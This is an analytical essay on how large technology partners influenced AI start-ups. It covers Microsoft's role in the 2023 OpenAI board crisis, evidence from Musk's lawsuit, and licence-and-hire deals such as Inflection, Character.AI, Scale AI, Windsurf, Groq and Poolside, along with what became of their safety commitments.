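In practice the directors knew little about what OpenAI released. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. McCauley had also heard about the unreviewed test in India from an employee rather than from Altman. A board that learns of a launch afterwards can't delay it, but it can replace the chief executive for not disclosing it.

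Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, recalled in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that the board's independent members had asked him to collect screenshots documenting their concerns. According to Piedmont Exedra, the resulting report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour safe AI development. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied much of the material.

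### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, signed Altman's dismissal and named Murati interim chief executive. Toner testified that they took no advice from Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Field and Lopatto's live coverage of the trial in The Verge. Murati called Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott at Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned. Several researchers also resigned that night.

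Microsoft did not publicly call for Altman's return. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) responded on Friday that the company remained committed "to Mira and the team" and assured customers that its agreement with OpenAI gave it full access to everything it needed.

Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and planned to file them on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, or more than $32 million for each of its 770 or so employees. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins,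 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion.

On Sunday the directors were still discussing whether Altman might return. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the others to agree on an arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". If Altman's account is accurate, Nadella was negotiating with a director over the leadership of a company in which he had no vote.

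The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive instead. Murati told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, together with colleagues. In the same statement he said he looked forward to working with Shear, so Microsoft was preparing for either outcome.

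By Monday about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. In interviews that day, Nadella called for changes in how OpenAI was governed, saying that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

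Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of three: the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman did not immediately rejoin the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

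### How a job offer can weaken a board

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because most employees, even unhappy ones, will stay. Leaving is risky for each of them unless many others leave too, and a partner can remove much of that risk.

Suppose Tern has 100 employees, and its board dismisses the chief executive for hiding test results. Thirty will resign whatever anyone else does. The other seventy would like to follow, but they don't want to give up their shares for a new company that may never get enough chips, so each will go only if at least fifty others do. Because only thirty resign, the rest stay and the board carries on.

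Now suppose Holloway offers every employee a job with the same computers and promises to match their shares. Each of the seventy will now leave once twenty others have. Thirty are already going, so all seventy follow and the board has no employees left. The offer has this effect without making anyone more loyal to the chief executive. But if sixty people had been ready to resign from the start, the other forty would have followed even without the offer.

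Most employers could match the salaries, but elsewhere the team would have to rebuild its models from scratch, whereas Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology. Microsoft's 2023 agreement also let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later testified that he meant computing power, products such as Copilot, and the API, and that he had wanted to reassure people that everything would not collapse with OpenAI. OpenAI's employees could likewise conclude that their own work would survive.

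The offer also changed what the board could achieve by standing firm. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want him in charge of AGI. A board that feared reckless development might well accept a mass resignation if it slowed the work. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would lead much the same researchers, on the same computers, outside the nonprofit's control. Dismissing him could then leave the directors with less say over his work than before.

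Toner's testimony supports this reading. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. She lost her board seat in the dispute, so she might prefer to blame outside pressure, but she is one of the few people who can describe how the offer affected the board's thinking.

Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He testified that OpenAI employees were already planning to leave, and that he wanted to keep them from starting a rival or joining one such as Google. McCauley testified that Nadella had seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Both could be right, since Nadella could have hoped for Altman's return without demanding it. Even if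 he offered to hire the employees only to protect Microsoft, the offer would have put pressure on the board.

### Loyalty, a share sale and the board's own mistakes

Altman might have returned without Microsoft's help. At 7:31 on Sunday morning, before the public job offer, Scott emailed colleagues that a "whole horde of researchers" had contacted Altman and Brockman on Friday and said they would resign (email reprinted in *Why Sam Altman was fired*). By Saturday, other investors were pressing for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). On Sunday night Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", which suggests that the directors had considered reinstating him before Nadella announced anything.

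Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was due to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Even an employee with no opinion of Altman could want him back to save the sale, which went ahead after he returned.

This explanation doesn't account well for the timing. The board had already withstood a weekend of pressure from staff and investors when it appointed Shear. It gave way only after Microsoft had made its offer public and almost the whole staff had threatened to accept it, which suggests the offer mattered. However, Sutskever changed sides over the same two days, leaving only three of the four original votes. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He doesn't name Microsoft's offer as the reason in the published accounts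 of his testimony, though a mass move to Microsoft was the most likely way for OpenAI to collapse.

The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and he called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Toner faulted Murati for not telling her team that her complaints had contributed to the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and didn't realise "that she was the wind". If the directors had published their evidence and Murati had stood by it, more employees might have stayed despite Microsoft's offer to hire them.

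Loyalty and money evidently made many employees willing to leave. Microsoft gave them a place to go together, which probably helped to turn a damaging wave of resignations into a threat to the whole company. The record doesn't show how many would have left without that option, so it can't establish that Microsoft decided the outcome. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) appeared the day after the announcement, but employees and other investors also got what they wanted, so Microsoft's benefit doesn't establish it either.

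### The texts about new directors

On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. The court released the names in May 2026, during Nadella's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Scott's response to Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business, was "Strong strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out that Gordon had links to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. The executives approved of several other people, including Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb. Nadella's suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation.

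Microsoft didn't get most of what it wanted, though GeekWire called its influence over the new board "something closer to a shadow veto". It suggested 13 or 14 people, none of whom joined the first new board, according to The American Bazaar. Only one of them, Desmond-Hellmann, ever joined, in March 2024. Smith warned that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky a choice. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". Nadella asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers joined the board.

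According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions. He also said that the board could have ignored his opinions. Asked what options Microsoft would have had in that case, he answered "None". Taylor similarly testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed its successors. But Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the new directors.

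Toberoff's version is hard to reconcile with Summers' appointment over Smith's objection. But Taylor's point is only about who had the legal power to appoint directors. Altman wanted to know whether Microsoft could accept the new board, with good reason, because Microsoft was his alternative if the talks failed. The published texts contain no evidence that the outgoing directors would have chosen Greene or Gordon without Microsoft's objections, so they don't establish that those objections changed the result.

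### Rights to technology, and a right over mergers

Nadella also testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*. Michael Wetter, who works on acquisitions and investments at Microsoft, said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board. No known term of the contract let Microsoft stop the board from dismissing Altman on 17 November, which is consistent with both men's statements.

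However, Microsoft had rights over corporate decisions as well as technology. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed more than half of the money in OpenAI's commercial partnership. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any such decision by itself. The memo supports Dario Amodei's account of a clause that let Microsoft veto a merger.

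That right could have mattered during the crisis, because the board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors might have seen a merger as a way to continue OpenAI's work under someone whose views on safety they trusted more. Amodei declined to negotiate, so Microsoft never had to decide whether to object. It's also uncertain whether the 2019 terms still applied unchanged, and whether they covered every kind of merger the nonprofit could have arranged.

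OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its commercial business in 2025, even though Microsoft had no vote on the board. Wetter testified that Microsoft's rights covered the change. A large investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. The decision concerned ownership and money, and the testimony doesn't connect it to a particular test or release.

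### What the verdict settled

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury, which was only advisory, deliberated for about two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The finding defeated Musk's claims that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

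The jury did not decide whether those claims were true. It also did not reach the separate question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Microsoft influenced OpenAI.

Even a verdict on that question would have been little evidence about safety decisions. In Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), Microsoft's lawyer Jay Jurata explained that the jury would have had to find that Microsoft knew of a breach and substantially assisted it. A partner could speed up releases without knowing of or assisting any breach, and it could assist a breach of trust that had no effect on testing.

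In a 2020 tweet, Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyers presented the tweet as proof that he had known the grounds for his complaint for years, and they could win on that point whether or not the tweet was accurate.

The exhibits and testimony remain useful whatever the verdict. But Musk's side selected many of the documents to support its case, and most of the witnesses had interests to protect. The texts from November 2023 are the strongest part of this record because they were written while the outcome was still undecided.

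### From new directors to safety decisions

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He said the board needed the "right sort of maturity" so that OpenAI wouldn't "blow up", according to GeekWire. In an email on the Sunday of the crisis, Scott wrote that two directors from the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about dangerous AI, would like endless money to build such systems "just to study and ponder". He attributed the dismissal mainly to a dispute over chips and to Sutskever's resentment of a colleague's promotion, and didn't mention the complaints about Altman's honesty.

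Scott and Nadella evidently gave little weight to the old board's safety concerns. That makes it more plausible that a board they preferred would be less cautious, but it isn't evidence of what the new directors did.

OpenAI's later safety record is mixed. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and the company soon disbanded the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever testified that this team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". OpenAI also broke up a team that studied its readiness for AGI that year, and the hurried tests of GPT-4o took place under the new board. But the nonprofit's board later had a safety committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported Taylor's testimony that the nonprofit's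 board must have this committee.

None of this can be traced to Microsoft from the public evidence. Kolter's name doesn't appear in the published texts. Sutskever's departure is a more immediate explanation for the end of the Superalignment team, and OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's launch date. It's also unclear whether the old directors would have acted differently, since they hadn't known that ChatGPT was about to launch.

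An argument that Microsoft weakened safety through the new board has to establish that its offer brought Altman back, that his return produced a less cautious board, and that this board then changed a particular decision. If we gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it, the whole argument would have a chance of only

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

The percentages are invented, but even someone who finds every step likely should doubt the conclusion until there is direct evidence for it.

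The trial produced more direct evidence about an earlier release. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella answered that sooner was best. The paid version came out on 1 February, after a delay that Altman attributed to legal issues. OpenAI had invited Microsoft to influence the release date, but the exhibits don't show that Nadella's answer changed it.

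Microsoft's money seems to have had more effect on OpenAI's priorities. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue for Microsoft to keep investing. OpenAI then expanded its sales staff and its business products. This is good evidence that the prospect of investment shaped what the company worked on, though it doesn't show whether anyone shortened a safety test to reach the target.

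### The observer's seat and the next dismissal

After the crisis, Microsoft sought more warning of OpenAI's decisions. *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft did get an observer's seat, but gave it up in July 2024. *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s* (Meyer, 2024) noted that Apple, which had just agreed to put ChatGPT in its software, would not observe the board's meetings either.

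An observer might have learned of plans to dismiss a chief executive before the public did, although directors can meet without observers. No published record attributes a change in OpenAI's testing or releases to Microsoft's observer. Microsoft put the most pressure on the board while it had no seat of any kind, so it could still make another job offer after giving up its observer seat.

Directors at other start-ups can learn from the episode even if their partners say nothing to them. If they want to dismiss a chief executive for skipping a safety review, they now have to consider who might hire the company's staff. They may decide to tolerate the skipped review, and outsiders would probably never find out.

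The threat is much more expensive to carry out against a large company. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth about $852 billion, roughly ten times its value in the 2023 share sale. If the cost of matching employees' shares had risen in proportion, Microsoft's $25 billion plan would have cost

$25 billion × (852 ÷ 86) ≈ $248 billion.

This is only a rough guide, because employees' share of the company has changed and a partner could hire just the most important researchers. A start-up with a few dozen employees and one supplier of computers has much more reason to worry.

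## When the partner hires the staff and licenses the technology

Microsoft never had to carry out its November 2023 plan to hire OpenAI's employees, but in March 2024 it did something similar at Inflection, a much smaller start-up that made a chatbot called Pi and the models behind it. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and paid for a licence to its technology. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive.

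A deal to hire a start-up's staff and license its technology can redirect the start-up's work more completely than a minority stake can, because the larger firm then employs the people it would otherwise have to persuade.

### How the deal works

The fullest public description of such a deal is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. The deal had five parts:

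- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date. Inflection could go on using the technology and license it to others.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
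- It agreed to lend Inflection some of the people it had just hired, to provide technical support for a transition period.

The CMA removed the sums from the published decision. StartupTalky's *Google Taps Windsurf Talent to Supercharge AI Push* put the whole deal at $650 million.

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares and takes over the company with its contracts, debts and promises. When the partner hires the staff and licenses the technology instead, the shareholders keep their shares and get cash in other ways, often from the licence fee. Microsoft's job offers depended on Inflection and its shareholders first giving up their claims, so the investors had to be satisfied before any staff moved. Members of the public who relied on Inflection's safety promises had no such claim, and the deal didn't require their agreement.

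Microsoft told the CMA that it hadn't wanted the whole company, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or brand. It also said it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

The people who negotiate such a deal may also be negotiating their next jobs. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* describes a $17 billion licence fee for all of Groq's backers and a separate $3 billion pool of Nvidia shares for engineers who transferred. Two former engineers have sued Groq's old board and its former chief executive, Jonathan Ross, who also went to Nvidia. They allege that the arrangement kept billions of dollars from the other shareholders. Groq calls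 the suit meritless. The lawsuit is about money, but the same conflict of interest could affect safety, since an executive who will soon work for the partner has less reason to insist that it adopt the start-up's safety rules.

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much of the value lies in the people. According to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the assets it can value separately. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. The goodwill's share was

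14.4 ÷ (14.4 + 2.5) ≈ 0.85.

The CMA reasoned similarly about AI models, saying they can quickly become obsolete unless an expert team keeps developing them. So if a start-up keeps its technology but loses its team, the technology can quickly lose value.

Suppose Tern, a start-up, has promised the public that its five safety testers must approve every release. Holloway, a large technology company, then licenses Tern's newest model and hires 90 of its 100 employees, including four of the testers. The promise still binds Tern, which has one tester left and hardly anyone to train another model. Holloway has the model and four testers, but it never made the promise. If Holloway releases the model the following week without consulting any of the testers, neither company has broken a promise. If Holloway had instead bought a fifth of Tern's shares, the testers would still work for the company that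 made the promise.

But employees can refuse to move. Microsoft told the CMA that some of Inflection's staff stayed or went elsewhere, and that it hadn't known in advance how many would accept its offers.

### Inflection's promises after its staff left

Inflection had about 70 employees, according to Digitpatrox's *CMA clears Microsoft of anti-competitive behavior with Inflection AI ‘arrangements’*. Two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, became chief executive and chief scientist of Microsoft AI, Microsoft's new consumer products division.

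The CMA concluded that the team continued Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. Microsoft replied that the new employees worked only on Microsoft's own projects, centred on Copilot. Both accounts could be true if the team built its ideas for Pi into Copilot. But the CMA removed most of the evidence from the published decision, so outsiders can't tell which planned models or features moved.

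Inflection shifted towards business customers and offered them its latest model, Inflection-2.5, including through Microsoft's cloud. In August 2024 it said it would limit how much free users could talk to Pi, to reduce the load on its chips, and would let them export their data.

Before the deal, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (October 2023) stated that the company's safety team was independent of the product and technical teams, and that its decisions could require the company to delay a launch or scrap a feature. Under the policy, a model that failed Inflection's internal standards could not launch. Inflection also promised a technical safety paper, a wider programme of rewards for reporting faults, and more specialised testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

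Inflection was also one of the first seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, in July 2023. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) lists red-teaming, publishing its product's known limitations, and sharing safety findings with governments and other companies.

Inflection remained formally responsible for these commitments, because it had made them and still existed. The CMA's published list of agreements doesn't include a transfer of the commitments to Microsoft, though the redactions leave some doubt. The staff who moved joined a company that had made the same White House commitments, but Inflection's own policy, with its independent team, did not apply to Microsoft's products.

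Inflection also made new promises after most of its staff had left. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names it among the companies that agreed in May 2024 to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still showed Inflection without one. The loss of staff may explain this, but Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which hadn't lost their teams in such a deal, were also listed without one.

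Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 measures, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Inflection met 11 of the 30, or 36.7%, while the first seven signatories averaged 69%. The study notes that when MIT Technology Review asked those seven about their progress in 2024, only Inflection didn't respond. Nobody scored Inflection this way before the deal, so its score could be low because staff left or because it was a small company that had never published much.

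However, only Inflection and Google got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. The researchers based this on safety assessments before launch and on the teams' authority to use "a full range of tools" to block malicious users. Inflection's October 2023 policy uses the same phrase. Inflection therefore probably earned the point, at the end of 2024, for a team it had described five months before Microsoft hired most of its staff. The researchers' method didn't require them to check whether that team still existed.

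A start-up can also stop being subject to a commitment without breaking it. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. If Inflection stopped building such models, it had none left to test under the commitments, while its former researchers could keep building them at Microsoft under Microsoft's procedures.

Microsoft changed what Inflection's people worked on and who supervised them. The public record doesn't show how many of the safety staff moved, what authority they had afterwards, or whether they made any Microsoft release safer.

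### Google, Character.AI and the lawsuits over harm to minors

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, started it in 2021 and returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a deal that included a licence to Character.AI's technology. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* puts the deal's value at about $2.7 billion.

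In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character had encouraged it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she argued for strict liability, which would make the companies responsible for foreseeable harm to minors without proof that they had been careless. Other parents sued in Colorado, New York and Texas, alleging that chatbots had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts.

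According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the plaintiffs named Google as a defendant because of the 2024 deal. But Setzer died in February 2024, six months before the deal, so neither the licence nor the founders' return to Google can have contributed to his death. A case against Google would have to rest on something earlier. Nolan (2026) points out in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they left. However, having once employed two engineers is very different from deciding how their later product treated teenagers.

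A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants settled four other cases. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The companies didn't disclose the terms.

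The settlement did not determine whether Google was responsible for any of the harm. Companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so Google's agreement isn't an admission. A trial might have revealed internal messages about what Google knew and asked for, as Musk's lawsuit did for Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that other litigation continued in 2026, so some of that evidence may still become public.

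Character.AI said it barred minors from its platform in October 2025, fourteen months after the Google deal. This safeguard was much stronger than a filter because it removed the users at greatest risk. By then the company had been fighting Garcia's lawsuit for a year, which explains the ban more easily than the licence does. Google was also a defendant and may have wanted the ban, but no request from it appears in the accounts of the settlement. Evidence that Google shaped the decision might be a licence term about younger users, or a dated message in which Google asked for age limits before Character.AI had planned them.

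The deal may still have affected safety in less visible ways. Character.AI lost the two people who knew its technology best, which could have made faults harder to correct. Their departure could also have made it easier for new managers to restrict a product they hadn't invented. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know who handled safety at Character.AI and what protections teenagers had before and after August 2024, as well as what new models the company had planned.

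### Meta's 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake (Fortune, 2025). Scale's main business was preparing training data for AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, by having workers label images and text. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left with a small group of employees to work on "superintelligence" at Meta.

Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* asked whether Meta's deal with Scale was more like Microsoft's investment in OpenAI or its treatment of Inflection. It had features of both. Most of Scale's staff stayed, and the company kept operating, with its chief strategy officer as interim chief executive. But Meta hired Scale's leader, and some of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders.

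At 49%, the stake was just short of a majority. The price implies a value for the whole company of

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion,

so another $300 million or so would have taken Meta to half. That wouldn't have given Meta control, because its shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

Newcomer reported, from a person familiar with the terms, that Meta would transfer its voting rights in Scale to Wang. CDO Magazine reported that he also kept his seat on Scale's board. If both reports are right, a senior Meta employee had a large say in running Scale. As a director he would have a legal duty to act in Scale's interests, but Meta would be paying his salary. Amazon, which holds 14.6% of Anthropic and has no seat on its board, has no comparable arrangement. Meta still counts as a partner without ownership, but only because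 the votes belonged to Wang personally.

Scale signed the White House commitments in September 2023. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that it met 11 of their 30 measures, the same number as Inflection. They stopped collecting evidence six months before Meta's investment, so their score could be used to compare Scale before and after the deal, but nobody has yet made that comparison. The reports of the deal don't mention Scale's safety staff or any change to its commitments.

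Meta's investment could have affected safety at other companies more than at Scale. Developers use labelled examples to teach a model which requests to refuse, so a company that labels data can affect safety decisions about models it doesn't build. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that the agreement gave Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. Other customers might then have to wait, or worry that Meta would learn what they were working on. Axios noted that this raised doubts about Scale's future, and Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort* reported that Google and Microsoft were moving work away. A developer that changes supplier shortly before a launch may have less data for its safeguards, or may launch later, but these reports don't identify a release affected in this way.

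### Windsurf and the purchase that OpenAI didn't complete

A partner's licence can also affect which companies a start-up can buy. According to press reports, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property would reportedly have covered Windsurf's technology after the purchase. Microsoft sells a competing assistant, GitHub Copilot, and OpenAI didn't want Microsoft to have that technology. The two companies reportedly failed to agree on an exception, and the purchase lapsed in July.

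In a licence-and-hire deal, Google paid $2.4 billion and hired Windsurf's chief executive and senior engineers, according to StartupsTechVC, a newsletter. Another buyer later acquired the rest of the business.

A right to share technology can work like a right to block a merger, so Microsoft could obstruct OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf without a veto. Suppose, using invented values, that Windsurf was worth $3.5 billion to OpenAI if only OpenAI could use its technology, but $2.5 billion if Microsoft could use it too. At a price of $3 billion, OpenAI would gain half a billion dollars in the first case and lose half a billion in the second. The licence would therefore be enough to make OpenAI walk away, even if Microsoft had no objection to the purchase.

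The accounts of the dispute came largely from unnamed sources, and Windsurf's leaders may also have preferred Google's offer. If the accounts are accurate, Microsoft helped change a decision at OpenAI by refusing to give up a right under its licence. That decision was about a purchase, and nothing reported about it involved testing or safeguards. The same licence could matter more for safety if OpenAI wanted to buy a company with, say, a powerful tool for finding software flaws, because OpenAI would have to consider that Microsoft would get the tool too.

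### Later deals

By 2026 large companies were using licence-and-hire deals for start-ups of very different sizes. In May, Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind would pay about $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 researchers. In August Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that Poolside uses to build its coding models. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reported that Nvidia would also hire 109 of Poolside's staff, and that a letter about the deal denied it was an acquisition. Nvidia invested another $1 billion in Poolside, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside*.

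The table adds these deals to the earlier ones. The number of Groq engineers is the plaintiffs' estimate, reported in Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces după acordul de 20 de miliarde*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

| Deal | Price | People who moved | Licence | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed | The co-founders and some employees | Adept's intellectual property | The company without its co-founders |
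| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and senior engineers | Windsurf's technology | A business that another company later bought |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion for the licence, plus $3 billion in shares for engineers | Allegedly almost all the engineers, up to 200 | Non-exclusive, for Groq's chip technology | A cloud company that reportedly no longer designs chips |
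| Google and Contextual AI, May 2026 | About $100 million | More than 20 researchers, including the chief executive | Contextual AI's technology | The company without its chief executive |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 employees | Poolside's model-building software | An independent company, valued at $12 billion before the investment |

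A start-up's business can change greatly after such a deal. Groq now plans to fill its data centres with Nvidia machines built on the technology it licensed to Nvidia, Tom's Hardware reported. A model developer that made the same change would stop deciding when to release its own models and instead rent out computers that run other companies' models. Its old release policy might still be on its website, but it would have no models of its own to apply it to.

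### Do these deals rescue failing start-ups?

Defenders of licence-and-hire deals argue that many of these start-ups were already in trouble, and that their researchers are better off, and perhaps safer, in a large company. Heavybit's *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale* explains that hiring a start-up's team traditionally meant the start-up had failed and its board had found a soft landing. It places the Inflection and Adept deals in that tradition, though the Inflection deal involved larger sums.

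Inflection's position was weak. In February 2024 its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth by UK web visits among the 14 chatbots the CMA compared, and unlike many of its rivals it wasn't gaining users. The CMA thought Inflection would have faced significant challenges in winning customers and achieving its plans. Microsoft argued that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's future models. However, no one submitted to the CMA that it should judge the deal against anything other than pre-deal conditions, so no one had formally argued that Inflection would have collapsed without the deal.

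Poolside also needed help. According to Vested Finance's *Nvidia Is Buying AI Without Buying the Companies*, it had about six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips, missed the deadline and lost access. A developer in that position might cut testing to save chips or rush out a model to impress investors, so Nvidia's money could have made Poolside's releases safer. There is no public comparison of Poolside's testing before and after Nvidia's involvement.

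Other deals look less like rescues. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire staff from the company, a year after investors had valued it at $1.25 billion. Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion for the licence to Groq's technology alone, three months after Groq was valued at $6.9 billion. Meta's investment doubled Scale's valuation. Investors were not pricing these companies as failures, though the companies may have had problems that their valuations didn't reflect. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, argues that such deals often hollow out the company left behind.

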